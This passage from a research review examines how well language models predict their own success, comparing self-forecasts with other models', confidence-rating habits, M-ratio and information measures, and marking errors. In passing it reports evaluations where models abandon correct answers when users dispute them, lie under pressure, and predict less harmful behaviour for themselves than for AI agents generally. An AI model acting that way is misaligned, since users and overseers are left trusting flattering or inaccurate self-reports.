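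Language models also seem to share some difficulties that are specific to them. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had language models predict outcomes in 31 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. GPT-4o-mini's performance on each dataset correlated at about 0.70 with Llama-3.1-8B's. Each model's performance correlated less strongly with that of a conventional statistical program trained on the same data. A good control therefore has to include other language models, because a general measure of task difficulty would miss some of what language models share.

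A model's success at predicting its own results is hard to interpret without a comparison with other models' results. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), models sorted exam questions by how hard each would be for them. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, among questions with the same outcome, if the model wrote a longer answer. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, against 50% by chance. But an algebra problem probably takes any model more words than a geography question. Scoring each model's ranking against other models' results as well would show how much of its accuracy was specific to that model.

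### Swapping the forecaster

The most direct control is to have another model make the same predictions. A model with privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack, should predict its own results better than an equally capable outsider.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers then trained each model to predict whether its own answers and the other model's were correct, using about 10,000 graded answers each time, and tested the predictions on about 3,500 new questions. The predicting model saw only the question in one version and both the question and the answer in the other. The table gives the AUROC.

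| Forecaster | Whose answers | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen's | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama's | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama's | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which hardly differed between the forecasters when the answers were hidden. But these accuracies (83% for Qwen's answers and 78% for Llama's) were about the same as the share of questions each model got right, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well. The AUROC is therefore more informative.

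With hidden answers, Qwen predicted itself slightly better than Llama predicted Qwen (AUROC 0.763 vs. 0.732), but it also predicted Llama slightly better than Llama predicted itself (0.753 vs. 0.747), so Qwen may simply be the better forecaster. Subtracting the average score for the models' predictions of each other from the average for their self-predictions cancels out that difference and leaves 0.0125, roughly the sampling error of one AUROC in a test of this size. The same calculation gives 0.005 and 0.009 for two pairs of smaller models, so any advantage from self-knowledge must be very small.

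When the forecasters could see the answers, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did, because the task had changed from forecasting to marking. Suppose Llama has wrongly learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It will answer "Sydney" and then mark that answer correct, while a model that has learned the capital is Canberra will mark it wrong. Qwen got more of the MMLU questions right than Llama did (83.5% against 78.3%), so it was better equipped to mark the answers. It was even better at marking Llama's answers than its own, probably because the errors behind its own wrong answers also affected how it marked them.

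Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training, and self-predictions were no better than swapped ones (average AUROC 0.685 versus 0.694). Training on thousands of graded answers might have hidden a weak private signal in the trained models, but it can't explain this result.

Someone who only wants to know whether to trust a model's answer may not need the model to have self-knowledge. The researchers trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. It judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 when Llama judged its own answers without training.

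### Questions about AI agents in general

Researchers can also keep the same forecaster and change whose behaviour it predicts. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with six smaller models and three frontier models, testing the frontier models both with and without reasoning. One of their nine behavioural evaluations measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, separately for each academic subject. Others measure lying under pressure, demographic bias and accuracy.

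The model predicts its rate for each subject or situation, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that gives the same prediction every time scores zero. The model sees only a description of the situation in some versions and the exact test questions in others.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Description, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
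| Description, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Test questions, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did. When the model could see the test questions, the general question did better by 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 better to 0.03 worse.

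The average of the other models' answers correlated even more strongly, but this comparison is a little unfair because averaging reduces random error. The average would correlate more strongly even if no single model knew more. Blandfort and Pawar also compared models one at a time. A model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the predictions contained almost nothing specific to the model.

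That comparison also answers an objection to the general question, which is that a model might predict what AI agents do by working out what it would do itself, so that both questions would draw on self-knowledge. If so, its predictions should fit its own behaviour clearly better than any other model's. Preliminary accuracy data showed an advantage of 0.17 for the model's own results, but the advantage was only 0.03 in the final test.

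Blandfort and Pawar estimate, however, that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to a model. Even perfect self-predictions of accuracy could therefore hardly have been better than predictions based only on how hard each subject is for models in general.

The results are more informative where models behave differently from one another. In one evaluation, the model acts as an airline's agent while a customer presses for a change that the rules forbid, and nearly all the variation in behaviour was specific to the model. Self-predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.11 and general predictions at −0.09, a difference in the direction self-knowledge would produce. But each correlation is based on only seven situations, and the average of other models' self-predictions correlated more strongly, at 0.24.

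After the researchers controlled for how other models behaved, predictions made with the test questions in view still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the predictions may have drawn on something in the questions that the other models' average did not capture.

Models predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they saw a description and 9 when they saw the test questions.

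### The case for privileged access

An earlier swap test gave a very different result. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict single features of their own answers. For example, a model had to give the second letter of the answer it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions about its own answers, and trained other models on the same amount of data about that model's answers.

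On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted them. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, by an average of about 15 percentage points, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

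Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. Afterwards, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they were not based only on what it had learned about its old behaviour.

These findings are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues because the models were predicting different things. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model can work out the answer internally and take the second letter. To predict whether the answer is right, it also needs accurate information about the subject. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can predict exactly what it will write and still wrongly predict that the answer will be right. Binder and colleagues point out this difference themselves.

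Models' advantage at predicting themselves also disappeared on questions closer to everyday self-knowledge. When asked whether Llama would change its answer if challenged, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. No model could usefully predict features of a long answer, such as whether its film review would be favourable, and a coding agent's work is far longer. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with Llama-3.3-70B and found the same limit. Its accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

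Similarity between models could also explain a model's advantage in predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes research suggesting that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. Every model resembles itself most, so it should predict itself best even without special access. The researchers found no further advantage after accounting for this similarity. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are, and concludes that the models do not introspect about what they know of language.

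Newer experiments have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as accurately as their own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and general ability mattered at least as much as whose behaviour was being predicted. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. But the outside models came from different model families, so their dissimilarity to the models they explained could also account for this result.

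### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that swap tests can hide privileged access. If two models get the same result on 80% of questions, one model's estimate of whether it knows the answer will also predict the other model's result most of the time. The first model can then match the second model's self-prediction without any information about the second model.

To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used activations recorded while that model read the question, and others used those of a different model. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations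 of model and dataset, but in mathematics they still gave no advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that models differ in which facts they have stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. The advantage grew in the deeper layers, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts.

The effect is small. In a version of the analysis that added a larger outside model, the advantage in AUROC on factual questions was between 0.015 and 0.034 for the three original models. The published figures imply that the classifiers using a model's own activations had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.80 on all questions, but only 0.50 to 0.57 on questions where the models disagreed. These questions tend to be borderline and therefore hard to predict, but the drop suggests that most of the classifiers' success came from information the models share.

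Selecting only questions where the two models' results differ also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If its activations indicate whether it will answer correctly itself, they give the wrong prediction for the other model on every one of these questions. Part of the measured advantage therefore comes from the outsider doing worse than usual. The advantage is still evidence that the activations contain something specific to each model, because information about general difficulty would not favour either one.

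Ashuach and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations and did not ask the models for forecasts, so their results don't show whether a model can report this information. A classifier could also detect quantized models' precision from their activations, yet the models failed to report it. The researchers did not test programming, so we don't know whether coding agents have a similar signal.

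### A test that would isolate self-knowledge

Cocchini and colleagues dealt with the same confound in the errand choice test by giving more weight to choices that depend on having two working arms. Tasks that every model solves are like the choice between the television and the tray, and questions on which models disagree are like the choice between the bucket and the T-shirt. The healthy volunteers' answers serve much the same purpose as Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general. But Cocchini and colleagues could work out in advance how a paralysed arm should change the answers, whereas AI researchers have to test each model to find its strengths.

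For coding agents, researchers could take two models, A and B, with similar pass rates and have each attempt every task 20 times. With only one attempt per task, two models that each had a 50% chance of success would get different results half the time by luck, which self-knowledge could not predict. The researchers would keep 20 tasks that A nearly always solves and B nearly always fails, and 20 with the opposite pattern, so each model would solve about half of the 40 tasks. If both models always forecast a 70% chance of success, they would be equally overconfident. Knowing which tasks are hard for models in general would not help either model predict which ones it would solve.

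Both models would forecast A's results after seeing only the tasks. These invented averages show how to read the answers.

| A's forecasts for A (A's tasks / B's tasks) | B's forecasts for A (A's tasks / B's tasks) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | Neither model knows A's strengths |
| 75% / 45% | 75% / 45% | A's strengths are apparent to outsiders |
| 75% / 45% | 60% / 60% | A has information about itself that B lacks |

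The researchers would repeat this with forecasts of B's results, to check whether A is simply the better forecaster. They would also need to test a model similar to A, such as one with the same original training but different later training. If that model forecast A's results as well as A did, similarity would be enough to explain A's success.

Researchers could extend the quantization experiments by damaging only one of A's abilities, such as database programming, without telling A. If the damaged version noticed its deficit, it would predict lower scores for itself than an intact copy predicts for itself, but only on database tasks. The intact copy should also predict the damaged version's scores, after researchers tell it that the other version may have changed but not how. If the intact copy also singled out the database tasks, the damaged version might have lowered its forecasts only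 because any model would expect performance on those tasks to be easily damaged.

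## Rating habits and scoring errors in measures of AI confidence

A model's stated confidence depends partly on what it can detect about the task and partly on its response style, meaning its habits in using the scale.

### Round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100* (2026), Dai and Wang gave six models 3,136 questions from tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three values it used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

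| Model | Most frequent rating | Share of its ratings | Answers that were right at that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |

Gemini and Maverick were equally accurate, so the difference between Gemini's confidence rating of 100 and Maverick's 90 reflects their rating habits. Rounding can also hide a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model had grounds to rate the right ones 97 and the wrong ones 93 but rounded both to 95, its AUROC would be 0.5.

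Calibration error also becomes unstable when most ratings fall on a few values. Researchers calculate it by sorting the ratings into groups, so the result can depend heavily on where the groups begin and end. For GPT-5.2's answers to general knowledge questions, ten groups of equal width gave an error of 0.082, while ten groups with equal numbers of answers gave 0.051.

Dai and Wang then tried 12 other scales, telling the models each time that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. Of the scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, the 0 to 20 scale gave the lowest calibration error for all six models. The error was modestly lower than with the usual scale, falling from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.17 to 0.15 for Qwen3-30B.

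The models adapted poorly to less familiar scales. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 80 means half confident, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3% of the range. On a scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of every model's ratings were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 allowed numbers are. Qwen3-30B also gave numbers well outside that range in 21% of its replies.

The researchers attribute the habit to how often round numbers appear in the models' training text. In two models whose internal probabilities they could inspect, multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability when the model was about to give a rating from 0 to 100. This confirms the preference but doesn't show its cause.

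### Screening for uninformative answers

Habit may dominate some models' ratings so much that researchers should not interpret them at all. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, borrowed a remedy from personality questionnaires, which include scales for detecting people who answer carelessly or try to look good. Twenty models answered 524 questions and, after most answers, chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was right.

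Cacioli flagged a model if it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdrew at least half of its right ones, or withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones. Another rule flagged models that withdrew answers most other models kept. The rules flagged four models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, which kept 97% of its wrong answers.

The correlation between keeping an answer and that answer being right averaged 0.18 in the other 16 models, compared with −0.20 in the four that failed. This difference supports the screen less than it seems to, because three of the four failed partly for withdrawing right answers more often than wrong ones, which guarantees a negative correlation.

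DeepSeek-R1's correlation was −0.80, so its choices contained a lot of information, but in reverse. On 37% of the questions it got right, it both withdrew its answer and bet that the answer was correct. It may have misunderstood what withdrawing meant, much as a patient can misread a rating scale.

Like the check items in the VATA-m, the screen catches only extreme habits. A hypothetical model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed the screen, although its choices were unrelated to which answers were right.

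### Sensitivity, criterion and confidence

Even without rounding, AUROC is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge because it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in experiments on perception, explains why and offers a correction.

Suppose a model has to decide whether each of many sentences is positive or negative. In the theory, each sentence provides some amount of evidence. The amount is higher on average for positive sentences, but it varies from sentence to sentence in a normal distribution. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a cut-off called the criterion, *c*. Its sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. (This is not the same as the sensitivity of a diagnostic cut-off.)

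Researchers calculate both numbers from the model's answers. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences it calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it calls positive. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84%) = 1 and *z*(16%) = −1.

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

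Two invented models show the difference between sensitivity and criterion.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Model B can tell the two kinds of sentence apart as well as Model A can, but it answers "positive" too readily. With equal numbers of each kind, this lowers its accuracy from 84% to 81%.

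A confidence rating is a judgement about whether an earlier answer was right. It should depend on how far the evidence lies from the criterion, since an answer based on evidence just above the criterion could easily be wrong. An ideal observer rates its confidence from exactly the evidence it used to answer. The theory then determines the AUROC of those ratings, shown here for a criterion of zero and a scale fine enough to avoid ties.

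| *d′* | Right answers | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four observers use their evidence perfectly, so the differences in AUROC come only from the difficulty of the task. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) explain that, in the extreme case, someone who answers at chance level is right only by luck and cannot tell which guesses are correct.

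Researchers correct for this by working backwards from the confidence ratings. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings. If a model's ratings have an AUROC of 0.80, the table suggests a meta-*d′* of about 2, although in practice researchers fit the whole pattern of ratings. Dividing meta-*d′* by the actual *d′* gives the M-ratio, which is 1 for an ideal observer. If the model's *d′* is 3, its M-ratio is 2/3 = 0.67, meaning that its ratings reflect about two-thirds of the evidence behind its answers.

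Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested the correction on three sets of data from people. From the hardest to the easiest version of a task, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. But the M-ratio rose slightly when Rahnev recoded the ratings to be higher overall, so it is not completely independent of response style. It is also unstable across days, with a reliability of only 0.42 when each day's M-ratio was based on 400 answers.

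### Three models on three two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They classified one sentence at a time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

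| Task | Model | *d′* | Meta-*d′* | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
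| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

AUROC and M-ratio mostly lead to the same conclusions within a task, but they diverge when the same model is compared across tasks. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second, while its M-ratio hardly changed. The second task was harder, so the lower AUROC doesn't indicate a serious loss of self-knowledge. GPT-5 used about the same share of the available evidence on both tasks.

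AUROC and M-ratio can rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on spoken and written ones (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's answers were easier to judge because its *d′* was much higher on its task.

Difficulty does not fully explain the differences between tasks. Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 on the first task to 0.77 and 0.69 on the others, so its ratings reflected a smaller share of the evidence on those tasks. A researcher who tested it only on positive and negative sentences would have overestimated the quality of its confidence ratings in general.

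Rating habits probably lowered some of the AUROCs as well. An ideal observer with a *d′* of 2.00 and a fine scale would have an AUROC of 0.80, but GPT-5, with a meta-*d′* of 2.00 on the second task, had only 0.73. The models used the full five-point scale only in the first task, and Mistral at times used essentially two of the five ratings. Using fewer ratings produces more ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5.

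Servajean and Servajean also ran an experiment that needed no confidence ratings. They told the models that wrongly giving one of the two answers would be risky, and measured how far the criterion moved. For GPT-5 on spoken and written sentences, it moved from −0.13 to −1.21 when one answer was risky and to 1.00 when the other was. The other two models' criteria usually moved in the right direction too, but by less.

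If a model avoided the risky answer by switching some of its answers at random, its *d′* would fall. In 23 of 27 comparisons, *d′* showed no clear change, which suggests that the models mostly switched the answers for which they had the least evidence. Three of the four exceptions involved GPT-5, whose criterion moved furthest, so selective switching may not explain all of its shift.

### An M-ratio for open questions

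The M-ratio requires a task with two possible answers, but most tasks that people give language models are not limited to two. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows what can go wrong when the M-ratio is used on other tasks. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 trivia and search-engine questions at seven randomness settings, giving 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average probability that the model computed across the pieces of its answer, so the preference for round numbers could not affect it.

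The first version of the study reported M-ratios, which divide meta-*d′* by *d′*. But a model answering a question such as who wrote *Middlemarch* does not choose between two options, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate *d′*. A researcher can instead treat right and wrong answers as the two categories to be distinguished, and the confidence level as the model's response. Both *d′* and meta-*d′* then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the M-ratio is near 1 however well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

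Cacioli later recognised this and withdrew the M-ratios. The small differences between models reflected the shape of their confidence distributions. Ranking the models by M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by the spread of their confidence on wrong answers relative to right ones (a rank correlation of 0.95).

The same objection seems to apply to part of Dai and Wang's study of rating scales. They report that the average M-ratio was highest on the 0–20 scale, at 0.82, compared with 0.76 on the 0–100 scale. But their questions were not two-choice tasks, and their formulas for *d′* and meta-*d′* both use the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence threshold. Their meta-*d′* formula is one that Fleming and Lau advise against, because its result changes with a general tendency to give high ratings.

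Changing the scale also changes which ratings count as high. With a threshold of 0.9, the high ratings are 91 to 100 on the usual 0–100 scale, 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only 10 on the 0–10 scale. The advantage of the 0–20 scale may come partly from these boundaries. Comparing the scales by AUROC would avoid the need for a threshold.

Cacioli's study of quantization, described earlier, also calculated M-ratios from trivia questions. If it used the same method, the change in which subjects had the highest and lowest M-ratios is weak evidence of how quantization affected the models' self-knowledge.

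### Metacognitive information

In the second version of the study, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from Dayan's *Metacognitive Information Theory* (2023). The new measure is how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right. Uncertainty is 1 bit when right and wrong are equally likely, and 0 when the outcome is certain.

Dayan illustrates the calculation with one person who judged 998 times whether a pattern tilted left or right.

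| Answers | Number | Right | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 998 | 855 (86%) | 0.593 bits |
| High confidence | 420 | 415 (99%) | 0.093 bits |
| Low confidence | 578 | 440 (76%) | 0.793 bits |

Someone who knows only the overall accuracy has 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether each answer is right. Someone who also sees the confidence rating has 0.093 bits for answers rated high and 0.793 for those rated low, an average of 0.499 weighted by the number of answers in each group. The rating therefore removes 0.094 bits, or 16% of the original uncertainty. Cacioli reports this proportion, which is 0 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it completely separates right answers from wrong ones.

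The measure works for open questions because it needs only confidence ratings and a record of which answers were right. However, it no longer corrects for difficulty. In Dayan's simulations, the proportion falls for an ideal observer as *d′* falls, just as AUROC does. In Cacioli's data, it also ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

### A scorer that rejected long answers

The second version reported that the less accurate a model was on the trivia questions, the more informative its confidence was (rank correlation −1.00). Mistral was the least accurate and had the most informative confidence, while Gemma-2 was the most accurate and had the least informative confidence.

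This result depended on how a computer program had marked the answers. The program accepted an answer if it exactly or nearly matched an entry on a list of correct answers. It would accept "George Eliot" but could reject "The novel was written by George Eliot", because the extra words made the sentence too different from the entry. People who checked 1,200 answers found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

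In the third version, dated July 2026, Cacioli had the program also accept any answer that contained a correct entry. This raised its agreement with the human markers from 0.76 to 0.86. The table shows the trivia results before and after the change.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
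| Llama-3-8B, base version | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral, which gave the longest answers, gained 13 points of accuracy and fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was 0.00 on the other set. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or stronger in that direction would occur by chance one time in six, so the results give little support to the original finding.

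Other findings were more robust. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Making the models' answers more random lowered their accuracy, but for three of the four it hardly changed how informative their confidence was. Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from answering only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. This is unsurprising, because informativeness and the gain in accuracy both depend on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama-3, and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2.

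Cacioli also writes that Gemma-2's confidence was the least informative on both sets of questions. The corrected figures support this for trivia, but on the other set Mistral's confidence was less informative (0.085, against 0.108 for Gemma-2).

The improved program still marks some correct answers as wrong. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18% of those it rejected were correct, and this error rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Small differences between the models could therefore change again.

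### When the reference standard is wrong

The faulty program is like an informant who exaggerates a patient's problems. In both cases, an error in the reference standard looks like a property of the patient or AI system being assessed.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and predict exactly that score. A scoring program that wrongly rejects 53% of the first model's correct answers and 26% of the second's would put their accuracy at 28% and 44%. These scoring errors alone would make the first model look 32 points overconfident and the second 16 points.

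The effect on AUROC depends on which answers the program marks incorrectly. Random errors pull it towards 0.5. According to a formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), if 10% of the marks are wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.80 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) + 0.1 = 0.74. The errors in Cacioli's study had the opposite effect on Mistral, whose AUROC was 0.86 with the faulty marks and 0.79 with the corrected ones, so they can't have been random. Mistral must have tended to give lower confidence to the correct answers that the program missed than to those it accepted, which made its confidence look more informative than it was.

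*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence measures and the methods used to mark answers often share errors. The study compared eight measures of a model's confidence on the same answers, marked in seven different ways, and the ranking of the measures changed with the marking method. Some measures gave lower confidence to longer answers, and some marking methods also penalised length. Under several of those methods, answer length alone did about as well as more sophisticated measures of confidence, but it ranked last when another language model did the marking.

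A similar problem arises when a caregiver rates both a patient's abilities and her own distress, because one bias affects both sides of the comparison. Using a language model to mark answers reduces the bias towards short answers, but a model that marks its own answers may mark its confident mistakes as correct, as in the Sydney example. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking any language-model marker against people's judgements.

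AI researchers can keep every answer and mark it again, but a clinician can't go back and observe the six months on which a husband based his ratings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes having people mark a sample of the answers to find out how often the automated marker recognises right answers and how often it recognises wrong ones. In the example above, dividing each model's measured accuracy by the share of its correct answers that the program recognised gives 60% for both models (28.2 / 0.47 and 44.4 / 0.74).

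The sample has to include enough answers from every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are especially prone to error, because a correction that suits one model may not suit another. Applying the second model's correction to the first would put the first model's accuracy at 38%, and it would appear 22 points overconfident.

Correcting the average also does not correct the AUROC, which depends on knowing whether each answer was right. It is safest to use tasks with answers that a program can check exactly, as in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026). Automated tests of code come close to this, but a test that rejects a working solution will make a coding agent look more overconfident than it is.
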